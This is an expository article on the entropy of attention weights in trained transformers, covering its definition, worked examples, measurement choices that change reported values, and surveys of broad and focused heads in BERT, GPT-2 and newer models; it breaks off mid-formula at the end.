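# Entropy of attention distributions across the heads and layers of trained transformers

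## Attention weights and what their entropy measures

Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head spreads its weight over a text. Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models. Each head mixes information from different places in the text, in proportions set by weights that sum to one. The entropy is close to zero when one place has nearly all the weight, and it is highest when every place has the same weight. Researchers compute it in trained models to compare heads and to look for clues to what each one does.

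Attention entropy is older than the transformer. Cheng, Shen and colleagues defined the attention entropy of a word in *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), which compared two ways of training translation models. Their models were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, and they produced a single set of weights over the source sentence for each translated word. In translation from Chinese, one model had an average entropy of 2.21 for the common English word "to" and 0.19 for the rare word "noticing". A transformer produces hundreds or thousands of sets of weights for every word, so it is hard to study them without a one-number summary.

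### Tokens, layers and heads

Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Google model in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and the models in *Ministral 3* (2026) have 131,000. Each token enters the network as a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), and the network revises these vectors in a series of layers. By the last layer, the vector for the word "bank" may carry information about whether the text concerns rivers or money.

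That information has to come from other tokens, and it travels through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. In its simplest form, a transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each token's vector separately. The attention part contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The layer combines their outputs and adds the result to the vectors it received.

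BERT-base and GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, each have 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. Much of the early work on attention entropy concerns these two models. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model that *RefineKV* (2026) uses for its experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Its heads share keys and values in groups of four, but each head has its own queries and therefore its own attention weights. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that uses all its parameters for every token, has 4,096 heads.

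### From scores to weights

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens that token can attend to, and the results determine the attention weights. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values.

For a single query the calculation starts with a score for each readable token, also called a logit. The score is the dot product of the query and that token's key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products), divided by the square root of their length d. A function called softmax then turns the n scores into n weights:

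pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three leaves the weights unchanged. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 doubles the differences and changes the weights to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which keeps the tokens in the same order but concentrates more of the weight on the first.

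Dividing the scores by the square root of d matters for entropy because it reduces their spread. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 128, undivided scores would then have a standard deviation of about 11, and softmax would usually put almost all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that such extreme weights leave almost no gradient, which training needs to improve the network's parameters. A trained network can still produce large scores by learning queries and keys with large norms, so the division affects the entropy at the start of training but doesn't limit how far it can change.

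### Encoders and decoders

The number of tokens that a given token can attend to depends on the kind of transformer. BERT is an encoder, so every token can attend to the whole input, to its left and right. Devlin and colleagues trained it to predict hidden words from the context on both sides. They also placed a classification token, [CLS], at the start of every input and used a separator token, [SEP], to mark off sentences. Both take part in attention like any other token.

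GPT-2, Llama and most current language models are decoders, which generate text by predicting the next token. A decoder would learn nothing useful if it could attend to later tokens during training, so it sets their scores to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, accordingly define GPT-2's attention weights only for the token itself and the tokens before it. The first token can attend only to itself, while the hundredth can attend to a hundred tokens, including itself.

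Recent designs further limit attention in some layers. The OLMo3 models in *ArchSpace* (2026) repeat three layers in which a query attends to at most 4,096 tokens, followed by one in which it attends to everything before it. In the Qwen3.5 models from the same paper, three out of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent method without softmax weights, so attention entropy is defined only for the fourth.

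### The entropy of the weights

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon looked for a measure of how uncertain an outcome is, given the probabilities of the possible outcomes. He required the measure to change continuously with the probabilities and, when all outcomes are equally likely, to grow with their number. He also required that if a choice is split into two successive choices, the total uncertainty equal the uncertainty of the first plus the uncertainty of the second multiplied by the probability that it arises. Only one formula meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

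Attention weights can take the place of the probabilities, since they too are non-negative and sum to one. The attention entropy of a query with weights p₁ to pₙ is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. The borrowing is formal. A head picks no token at random; it blends all of them at once, and H describes the shape of the blend. With the natural logarithm, ln, the unit is the nat. Some authors use logarithms to base 2 and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

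H is zero only when one token has all the weight. Its maximum is ln n, which it reaches only when all n weights are equal. Moving weight from one token to another raises H if it brings their two weights closer together. The maximum is the same for every query in an encoder, but in a decoder it rises with the token's position, from 0 nats at the first token to 0.69 at the second and 4.85 at the 128th. Over a text of 128 tokens, a head that always spread its weight evenly would therefore average 3.88 nats in a decoder and 4.85 in an encoder. Dividing H by ln n gives the normalised entropy, which lies between 0 and 1.

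Each query has its own entropy, and a head's entropy is usually reported as the mean over many queries and inputs. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, calculated this mean for each of BERT's 144 heads and found that some heads had very broad attention, especially in the lower layers. Published figures are not always comparable because papers calculate entropy in different ways. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) defines raw entropy, normalised entropy and a version restricted to the largest weights. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average of 1.21 for a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters when the first token is included and 2.61 when it is excluded.

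Entropy is easier to picture as a number of tokens than in nats. The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is the effective number of tokens, which is how many equally weighted tokens would have the same entropy. The idea comes from ecology, where MacArthur introduced an effective number of species, according to *Diversity from genes to ecosystems*. By this measure, a forest with fifty tree species, one of which outnumbers all the others, may be only as diverse as a forest with three equally common species.

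### A worked example with 128 tokens

Clark and colleagues gave BERT segments of up to 128 tokens, a convenient size for an example. The table shows the entropy of one query's attention weights under several patterns.

| Weights over 128 tokens | Largest weight | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 128 | 0.008 | 4.85 | 1.00 | 128 |
| 0.5 on one, the rest spread evenly | 0.50 | 3.12 | 0.64 | 22.5 |
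| 0.9 on one, the rest spread evenly | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 on each of two | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 0.9 on one, 0.1 on one other | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 1 on one | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Shannon's rule for successive choices gives the entropy of the row with 0.9 on one token and the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other 127. The first choice is between the favoured token and all the rest, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and its entropy is 0.325 nats. The second is among the 127 other tokens, and its entropy is ln 127, or 4.84 nats. The second choice has a weight of 0.1, so it adds 0.484 nats. The total is 0.81 nats, and exp(0.81) is about 2.2.

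More than half of that entropy comes from the tenth of the weight spread over the other tokens. If that tenth all went to one other token, the entropy would fall to 0.33 nats, although the largest weight would still be 0.9. The effect is stronger in the second row, where one token has half the weight and the effective number is still 22.5. Entropy is sensitive to long tails of tiny weights, so it can be moderately high even when one token has far more weight than any other.

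The effective number, the exponential of the entropy, is the number of equally weighted tokens that would give the same entropy. It is 2.2 for this row, although the query puts most of its weight on one token and about 0.0008 on each of the other 127. Ecologists also use other equivalents of this kind, which *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* presents as a single family, the Hill numbers. For the same row, counting every token with any weight gives 128, while dividing one by the sum of the squared weights gives 1.2, because it discounts small weights more heavily.

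At one extreme of the table, the weights are equal and the head's output is the average of the 128 value vectors. Matching queries with keys then has no effect, and every query in an encoder receives the same output. The average contains no information about token order except what the value vectors carry about position. At the other extreme, a single token has a weight of one, and the head copies only that token's value vector.

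All other cases lie literally in between. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the output always stays within the region the value vectors span, because it is a weighted average of them. For the 0.9 row, the output is nine tenths of one value vector plus one tenth of the average of the others. How far that last tenth moves the output depends on the value vectors, which do not appear in the formula for entropy.

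### From the shape of the weights to the work of a head

High attention entropy may reflect useful information spread across many tokens, rather than a failure to attend to the relevant ones. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) measured attention entropy in a recurrent German-to-English model and grouped the results by the part of speech of the word being produced. Attention was more spread out for verbs than for nouns. Only 49% of it fell on the German words that human annotators had matched to the verb, against 68% for nouns. Yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns on average. Much of the remaining attention for verbs went to subjects, objects, auxiliaries and adverbs, which can all affect the verb's correct form, so the broad spread seems to have been useful here.

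Low entropy is ambiguous for a different reason. H depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens receive them, so a head that always attends to the previous token can have the same entropy as one that attends to the subject of a verb wherever it appears. Vig and Belinkov used a separate measure, how much a head's weights vary between inputs, to distinguish heads that attend by position from heads that attend by content. One GPT-2 head put most of its weight on the previous token almost regardless of the text. It also had the highest score of all 144 heads for linking grammatically related words, because in their corpus a word has a direct grammatical relation to the word before it 42% of the time.

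A focused head may also contribute little to the model's prediction. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had nearly the same normalised entropy, between 0.22 and 0.24, but causal tests did not confirm a causal role for both. The paper concludes that a head can attend selectively without the prediction depending on it. Before drawing conclusions from entropy measured across a trained model's heads and layers, researchers therefore need to establish whether the shape of the attention weights shows what a head has learned to do.

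## Choices that change the measured entropy

Published figures for attention entropy usually average the entropies of thousands of sets of weights, and papers differ in what they average and what they leave out. The earlier example query, with 0.9 of its weight on one token and the rest spread evenly over 127 others, has an entropy of 0.81 nats, or 0.17 after normalisation. If the favoured token is the first, and it is dropped and the other weights are rescaled to sum to one, the entropy rises to 4.84 nats, the maximum for 127 tokens. The Rényi entropy of order 2, a different formula, is 0.21 nats for the original weights. Papers report all four kinds of figure as attention entropy, so comparing one kind with another is misleading.

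### Which queries count

In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure entropy only at the last token of each input, using three small Qwen3 and Llama models and 100 inputs from each of eleven benchmarks. A decoder predicts the next token from the last position, so that position has to gather the context, and processing one query per input takes little compute. They also cite earlier evidence that entropy rises smoothly along a text, which they argue makes the final value a stable summary. But if entropy rises along the text, the final value is near the top of the head's range and isn't typical of the head. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly at every position in a 128-token text, its entropy is 4.85 nats at the last token but averages 3.88 nats over the whole text.

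Measuring entropy only at the last token also leaves out what a head does at other positions. Vig and Belinkov found a GPT-2 head that attends from commas to the place name before them, probably to help predict the state or country that comes next. On prompts that end in a question mark, a last-token measurement would never capture this behavior.

In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) average over every token in a section of the text, such as the question or the answer. They compared this mean with the maximum and the minimum over tokens by training a classifier on each to predict whether the model had answered correctly. For Qwen3-8B on medical exam questions, the mean scored 0.95, the maximum 0.87 and the minimum 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions all three scored 0.92, so the effect of this choice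 can depend on the task.

### Dividing by ln n

Normalised entropy has the same maximum however many tokens are readable, but it can still change with text length when a head reads a fixed number of tokens. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens has a raw entropy of 2.30 nats in any text, but its normalised entropy is 0.77 when 20 tokens are readable and 0.30 when 2,000 are. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all readable tokens has a normalised entropy of 1 in both cases, while its raw entropy rises from 3.00 to 7.60 nats. Raw entropy tracks how many tokens a head effectively reads, and normalised entropy tracks how that number compares with the number available.

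The effective number of tokens is n raised to the power of the normalised entropy, where n is the input length. Chen and colleagues call a head high-entropy if its normalised entropy stays above 0.5 on all eleven benchmarks, whose average input lengths range from 78 to 3,760 tokens. A value of 0.5 means about 9 effective tokens for an input of 78 tokens and about 61 for an input of 3,760.

Choosing between raw and normalised entropy can reverse a finding. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* compares the lowest-entropy fifth of tokens with the highest-entropy fifth in each response that Qwen3 models write to mathematics problems. The low-entropy tokens attend slightly farther back in the text when entropy is normalised, but the high-entropy tokens attend much farther back when it is raw. This is probably because the maximum raw entropy rises with position, so the high-entropy group contains more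 late tokens, which have more distant text to attend to. The gap shrinks considerably when the analysis covers only the first 512 tokens of the response. Under every definition, though, the low-entropy tokens concentrated most of their attention weight on fewer positions.

The choice of n also matters in models whose layers limit how far back a query can attend. If a query can attend to only the latest 4,096 tokens of a 32,768-token text, equal weights on those tokens have a normalised entropy of 1 when n is 4,096 but only 0.8 when n is the full text length.

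### Leaving tokens out

Many heads put a large weight on the first token or a separator, which lowers their entropy however the rest is distributed. Vig and Belinkov found that GPT-2's heads put 57% of their weight on the first token of a sentence on average, and some put more than 97% there. They therefore dropped that token and rescaled the other weights. The resulting entropy depends only on how the weight is distributed among the remaining tokens, so a query that gives them 1% of its weight can have the same entropy as one that gives them all of it.

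To limit this effect, they excluded any query with more than 90% of its weight on the first token. But for a head that puts 97% of its weight there on average, the remaining queries are few and unusual, so its published entropy describes only the cases where it puts at least 10% of its weight on other tokens.

Leaving out the small weights also changes the entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* defines a top-k entropy, which keeps only the k largest weights (256 in the paper) and rescales them before applying the formula. For the query at the start of this section, keeping the ten largest weights reduces the entropy from 0.81 to 0.06 nats, while dropping the first token raises it to 4.84. The paper also has a fixed-window variant that keeps only the first 256 readable positions. This gives every later query the same maximum possible entropy, but for a token far into a long response, the window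 contains none of the recent context.

### Shannon entropy and Rényi entropy

The Rényi entropy of order 2 is

H₂ = −ln(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The order-2 Rényi entropy equals the Shannon entropy when a head spreads its weight evenly over some number of tokens and gives the others nothing. Otherwise it is lower, because squaring the weights makes small ones almost disappear. The two measures can rank heads in opposite orders. For example, a head that puts half its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly over 127 others has a Shannon entropy of 3.12 nats and a Rényi entropy of 1.38 nats. A head that spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens has 2.30 nats on both measures, so the first head is broader by Shannon entropy but more focused by Rényi entropy.

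Ostmeier and colleagues chose the Rényi entropy of order 2, H₂, because of its link to training. When a token's score changes slightly, its weight pᵢ changes at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). These rates add up to one minus the sum of the squared weights, which equals 1 − exp(−H₂). When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, this total is near zero, so small changes in the scores barely change the weights.

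They average this quantity rather than H₂ itself and call the result head entropy. Like normalised entropy, it lies between 0 and 1, but the two scales differ. For even weights on ten of 128 tokens, it is 0.90, while the normalised entropy is 0.47. It also changes little among broad heads, from 0.99 for even weights on a hundred tokens to 0.999 for a thousand.

### The order of averaging

Averaging attention weights across heads before computing entropy can give a higher value than averaging the heads' entropies. For example, if one head always puts all its weight on the first token and another puts all its weight on the second, each has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. Averaging their weights first gives 0.5 on each token, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. This is the same entropy as that of a single head that divides its weight equally between two tokens.

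Averaging the attention weights of several heads before computing entropy gives a value at least as high as the average of the heads' separate entropies, because entropy is concave. The curve of −p ln p bends downwards, so its height at the average of two weights is at least the average of its heights at those weights, and summing over tokens preserves the inequality. The two values are equal only when all the heads have identical weights. The difference between them measures how much the heads differ and can be as large as the logarithm of the number of heads, which is 3.47 nats for a layer with 32 heads.

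Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, average the attention weights across a layer's heads before computing entropy. Their method improves a model's answers by contrasting the predictions of its last layer with those of an earlier one, and two of its versions choose the earlier layer with the highest or the lowest entropy. This entropy doesn't measure how focused the individual heads are. If 32 heads in one layer each read a different single token, their averaged weights have an entropy of 3.47 nats. If all 32 heads in another layer spread their weight evenly over the same 20 tokens, the entropy is 3.00 nats, so the lowest-entropy rule would choose the layer where every head is broad. The rule may still pick useful layers, since it raised one LLaMA-7B score on a test of common misconceptions to 62.8%,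 from 56.5% with an existing method that ignores attention.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also averages attention across heads before calculating entropy, while Chen and colleagues calculate each head's entropy and then average. Their figures are therefore not comparable, even though both papers study Qwen3 models and divide entropy by ln n.

The same inequality applies to averages over queries or inputs. A head that always attends to the previous token has an entropy of 0 for every query, but averaging its weights over a text of 128 tokens gives an almost even distribution, with an entropy close to the maximum. The result also depends on whether entropies are averaged before or after they are converted to effective tokens. If half of a head's queries have 1 effective token and half have 128, the average is 64.5, but the exponential of their average entropy is only 11.3.

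### A second softmax

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, studied how the spread of attention affects gender bias in BERT and RoBERTa models that detect sexist or toxic text. To measure entropy, they average the attention weights of all heads in a layer, apply softmax to the result, and then calculate the entropy. They average this entropy over the tokens of a sentence and sum it over the layers. They took the procedure from *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022), where the printed equations include the same softmax step.

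The average of the heads' attention weights already sums to one, because each head's weights do, so it doesn't need the extra softmax that Zayed and colleagues say makes it a probability distribution. Softmax is designed for scores, which can differ by any amount. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.718, and no token can end up with more than 2.718 times the weight of another.

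With 128 tokens, a second softmax makes a fully focused attention distribution almost uniform. Suppose every head puts all its weight on the same token. The exponentials are 2.718 for that token and 1 for each of the other 127, which add up to 129.718. The new weights are therefore 0.0210 for that token and 0.0077 for each of the others. Their entropy is 4.844 nats, or about 127 effective tokens, compared with 4.852 nats for a uniform distribution. The correct entropy of the focused distribution is 0.

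Under the fairness study's printed formula, text length affects the measured entropy more than attention does. Perfectly even weights over 127 tokens have an entropy of 4.8442, slightly less than the 4.8444 of perfectly focused weights over 128, so adding one token can change the entropy more than switching from the most focused attention possible to the broadest. At a fixed length, changes in attention can raise the entropy by at most 0.16% for 128 tokens and 0.9% for 30. The study plots percentage changes in entropy, so any larger change at those lengths would mean that its code departs from the formula.

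Such a number can still show the direction of a change if the texts are the same and the paper reports enough decimal places, but not how focused any head is. Comparisons between texts of different lengths are nearly meaningless.

Zayed and colleagues' main result, that broader attention doesn't always reduce bias, doesn't depend on the measured entropy, because they changed attention directly. They multiplied the scores by a factor before the first softmax and then measured bias. On a Twitter dataset, the factor that gave the best fairness at an acceptable loss of accuracy was 0.5 for BERT, which evens out the weights, and 4 for RoBERTa, which concentrates them.

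Attanasio and colleagues maximise the entropy itself during training. The narrow range is less of a problem there, because an adjustable coefficient multiplies the entropy. They trained BERT on English tweets to detect misogyny and tested it for bias on artificial sentences built from templates. The model's score for separating hateful sentences about women from harmless ones rose from 71.0% to 80.1% with their method. But twelve heads that each read a different single token would already score 4.8517 of a possible 4.8520 nats, so a high entropy for the averaged weights doesn't require any head to spread its attention. They also use low average entropy to identify words likely to cause bias, but under the printed formula a word could be listed largely because it tends to appear in short texts.

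### Measures that differ from entropy

Several other measures also summarise attention weights in one number, and papers sometimes treat them as substitutes for entropy.

Confidence is a head's largest attention weight, averaged over queries. Elena Voita and colleagues used it in 2019 to describe the heads of translation models. Top-k mass is the sum of the k largest weights. Attention distance is the average number of tokens between a query and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Variability measures how far the weights for each input differ from the average weights at the same positions over all inputs. Vig and Belinkov sum the absolute differences and scale the total so that it runs from 0, for a head whose weights don't change with the input, to at most 1. They used only the first ten tokens of each sentence so that each position had enough data.

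Each row of the table has two patterns that one measure separates and another does not.

| First pattern | Second pattern | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.5 on one, the rest spread evenly over 127 | Confidence: 0.5 | Entropy: 0.69 and 3.12 |
| Equal on ten tokens | 0.657 on one, the rest spread evenly over 127 | Entropy: 2.30 | Confidence: 0.10 and 0.66 |
| 0.5 on each of two tokens | 0.9 on one, 0.1 on another | Top-2 mass: 1 | Entropy: 0.69 and 0.33 |
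| All on the previous token | All on the token 100 places back | Entropy: 0 | Distance: 1 and 100 |
| All on the token 10 places back | Equal on the 19 preceding tokens | Distance: 10 | Entropy: 0 and 2.94 |
| Always the previous token | One of ten positions, equally often, depending on content | Entropy: 0 | Variability: 0 and 0.9 |
| Always the previous token | Always equal on all 128 tokens | Variability: 0 | Entropy: 0 and 4.85 |

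A measure closely related to top-k mass is the number of tokens needed to reach a given share of the attention weight. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* reports this number for shares of 50%, 70% and 90%. Which head looks more focused can depend on the share chosen. A query that puts half its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly over 127 others needs 1 token to reach 50% but 103 to reach 90%. A query that spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens needs 5 and 9.

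Across GPT-2's heads, Vig and Belinkov found a correlation of 0.61 between attention distance and entropy, so heads with broad attention tend to attend farther back. But the head with the greatest average distance, 14.2 tokens in sentences that averaged 27.7, had an entropy of only 0.41 nats. It attends to individual words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart. Variability can be low whether entropy is low or high. The head that attends to the previous token had the lowest variability score, 0.004, and heads that spread their attention evenly can score equally low.

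### What a paper needs to state

For readers to compare its entropy figures with others, a paper needs to state:

- the inputs and their lengths, and which queries it measured;
- the formula and its unit, including anything done to the weights beforehand;
- which tokens and queries it left out, and whether it rescaled the remaining weights;
- whether it divided by ln n, and which tokens n counts;
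- what it averaged over (heads, queries, inputs, layers), and whether it did so before or after calculating the entropy.

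## Broad heads and focused heads

Trained transformers contain some heads that spread their attention over dozens of tokens and others that put nearly all of it on one. In 2019, Clark and colleagues showed this by measuring every head of the encoder BERT-base, and Vig and Belinkov did the same for the decoder GPT-2 small. Both models are small and dated, but surveys from 2025 and 2026 find the same extremes in newer designs, with most heads in between. Researchers agree less about what the broad heads do.

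### Every head in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs. The broad heads in the lower layers, especially the first, typically put at most 10% of their attention on any one word. The most concentrated distribution within that limit puts 10% on each of ten words, so their entropy is at least 2.30 nats.

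Clark and colleagues describe the output of such a head as roughly a bag of vectors, meaning a blend of the words in the segment that keeps no record of their order. They didn't test this, and the 10% limit can't establish it, because a head that attended to only ten relevant words would also stay within the limit. A direct test would be to shuffle the words and check whether the head's output changes.

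They also measured the entropy of the classification token's attention separately. In most layers it was close to the average for all tokens, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, or about 49 effective tokens. They attribute this to BERT also learning to judge whether the second half of an input follows the first. BERT makes this judgement from the classification token's final vector, which therefore needs information from the whole input. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it either. They could have done so by, for instance, measuring a model trained without that task. They did test their explanation for attention to separators.

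Four of BERT's more focused heads put over half their weight on the previous token on average, and five do so for the next token. Other heads link grammatically related words. In one layer 8 head, direct objects give the most weight to their verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% accuracy from always choosing the word two places back. This accuracy depends only on which word gets the most weight, so it doesn't measure how focused the head is.

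### Three heads in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov measured attention entropy in GPT-2 small on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, leaving out attention to the first token. Even at the end of a sentence of average length, the maximum possible entropy was about 3.3 nats, compared with 4.85 for BERT's longest segments. Many heads in the first two layers had high entropy, so GPT-2 small, like BERT, has broad heads near the input.

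A focused head can attend to distant tokens. In GPT-2, layer 4, head 11 is focused on the previous token. Layer 5, head 1, which follows repeated phrases, is also focused, with an entropy of 0.41 nats (about 1.5 effective tokens), but it attends 14.2 tokens back on average. In a 28-token sentence, a head that spread its weight evenly over all available tokens would attend about 7 tokens back on average, half as far as layer 5, head 1.

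Some researchers sort heads by how far away they attend rather than by entropy. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden tokens over several passes rather than writing from left to right. Pruning the farthest-reaching quarter of heads in each block did much more damage than pruning the nearest-reaching quarter. The gap widened with the distance between the hidden token and the relevant evidence. Entropy could not have produced this grouping, since it is low both for a previous-token head and for layer 5, head 1.

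A broad head isn't necessarily sensitive to content. One head in layer 0 spreads its weight roughly evenly over all earlier tokens, regardless of what they are. Vig and Belinkov's variability score, which measures sensitivity to content, was low for many heads in the first layers. The broadest heads always score low. If a head spreads its weight evenly over k of n tokens and the content determines which k, with every position equally likely, its variability is 1 − k/n. This falls to zero as k approaches n, so a head close to the maximum entropy can't be selecting much. Entropy doesn't determine whether a head in the middle of the range is sensitive to content. A head that spreads its weight evenly over half the tokens has a variability of 0 if it always uses the same positions and 0.5 if content determines them.

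*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later identified layer 5, head 1 as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and attends to the token that came next. It specializes in matches of several tokens in a row, while head 5 in the same layer mostly responds to single-token matches. As the matching stretch grew longer, head 1's direct contribution to the correct prediction rose sharply and head 5's stayed about the same. An entropy of 0.41 nats would be compatible with either kind of matching.

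The lowest layers of GPT-2 also contain heads that respond strongly to content. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) classified 30 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small by behavior, as 11 previous-token heads, 16 induction heads and 3 heads that detect whether a token has occurred before. All three detectors are in layers 0 and 1, where Vig and Belinkov found many broad heads. When a word is repeated, each detector puts 45% to 48% of its attention weight on the first occurrence, compared with less than 1% on a random earlier token when the word is new.

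Balogh first counted layer 3, head 0 as a fourth detector, but later reclassified it as a head that attends to all earlier text. In a control experiment, it responded to every new token as well as to repeated ones. Three ordinary heads included for comparison did the same, so the result is consistent with broad attention but doesn't establish it. Measuring the entropy of the head's attention would help settle the question.

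### Testing the bag-of-words explanation

A later online post, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, tests the idea that broad heads blend words without regard to order, though in GPT-2 rather than BERT. It separates each first-layer head's attention into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content. Six of the twelve heads share a positional pattern in which weight decays exponentially over about 50 tokens. Their combined output is approximately a bag of the previous 50 tokens, though it retains some information about order because recent tokens get more weight.

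A related post, *positional kernels of attention heads*, explains why this approximation works. Suppose the score of token i is the sum of a positional part aᵢ and a content part cᵢ. Its weight is then

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) exp(cᵢ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(aⱼ) exp(cⱼ) over all readable tokens j. If the positional pattern is broad and content has little effect, Z adds up many terms of moderate size, and their differences largely cancel out. Z then barely changes from one text to another, so each token contributes to the output almost independently of the rest. In a focused head, one or two terms dominate Z, and a new token with a high score takes weight away from all the others.

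If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the relative variance of Z is proportional to the sum of the squared positional weights. This sum also appears in the order-2 Rényi entropy of the positional pattern, so Z is more stable when that entropy is high. The argument is only approximate because tokens in real text aren't independent. It also requires the head's attention to depend only weakly on content, which can't be determined from the head's entropy alone.

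### Surveys of newer models

Broad heads near the input also appear in models given no explicit information about token position. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) plots the entropy of every head in such a model. Entropy is close to the maximum of ln n in the lower layers and ranges from 0 to that maximum across all heads.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, measured the mean entropy of each head in the 2023 open model Pythia-12B and compared it with a fixed threshold. In their theory, softmax over n independent, normally distributed scores becomes sharply peaked when the standard deviation of the scores exceeds roughly √(2 ln n), or 3.9 for 2,048 tokens. They converted this boundary into an entropy and found heads in the later layers below it, some with extremely low values.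 Real attention scores need not be normally distributed, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

Three other surveys count the heads at the extremes. Chen and colleagues looked for heads in Qwen3-0.6B that stayed broad, or stayed focused, across all eleven of their benchmarks. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) covers an experimental model that runs the same five blocks six times. *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025) trains a modified GPT-2 with a penalty that regulates its heads' entropy.

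| Survey | Heads | Broad heads | Focused heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 448 | 4, with normalised entropy always above 0.5 | 3, always below 0.06 |
| *Gated Recurrent Transformers* | 100 | 7, above 4.0 nats | 2, below 1.0 nats |
| *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* | 144 | 1 to 9, in the top quarter of the range | No count |

The counts are not comparable, because each survey has its own thresholds. A cutoff of 4.0 nats corresponds to about 55 effective tokens, so a head can pass it only if it can attend to at least that many. The survey of the recurrent model also puts five heads in separate categories for attending to the previous or current token. The other 86 fit none of its categories, so "broad" and "focused" better describe the ends of a continuous range than two types of head.

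The two extreme heads in the recurrent model are both in its first block. One attends to the previous token and has an entropy of 0.30 nats, while the other has 4.87 nats, or about 130 effective tokens. Heads largely stayed broad or focused through all six passes, even though the average entropy fell from 3.00 to 2.77 nats by the fourth pass and then rose slightly. This stability may be partly because each pass uses the same parameters.

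The number of broad heads also depends on how a model is trained. In the modified GPT-2, loosening the penalty's tolerance from 0.15 to 0.30 put nine heads in the top quarter of the range, up from one.

Chen and colleagues also found that Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which both have 28 layers of 16 heads, have very similar maps of entropy by layer and head. They conclude that the pattern is closely related to the architecture. But heads within a layer are numbered largely arbitrarily, so the architecture alone wouldn't make the same head number broad in two separately trained models. A match between individual heads seems more likely to come from something shared in how the two models were made.

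### Broad heads that may select by content

The four broad heads in Qwen3-0.6B are all in the first two layers, as in the 2019 studies, but Chen and colleagues interpret them very differently. They argue that these heads pick out tokens that matter for reasoning from across the whole text. Their evidence for this is a set of attention maps for sample problems from three benchmarks that highlight the tokens that together receive the top half of the weight.

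Chen and colleagues' entropy threshold is compatible with selection by content. On the benchmark with the longest inputs, it corresponds to about 61 effective tokens, less than 2% of the text. Those could be the 61 most relevant tokens or the 61 most recent. The sample maps fit the first explanation better, but they are only examples. Chen and colleagues also masked the heads, which tests whether the model needs them, not whether they select by content.

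*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) has a score that separates selective breadth from indiscriminate breadth. It studies a four-layer model that counts how often a target occurs in a long text. For each head, the score is

B = M exp(H) / N

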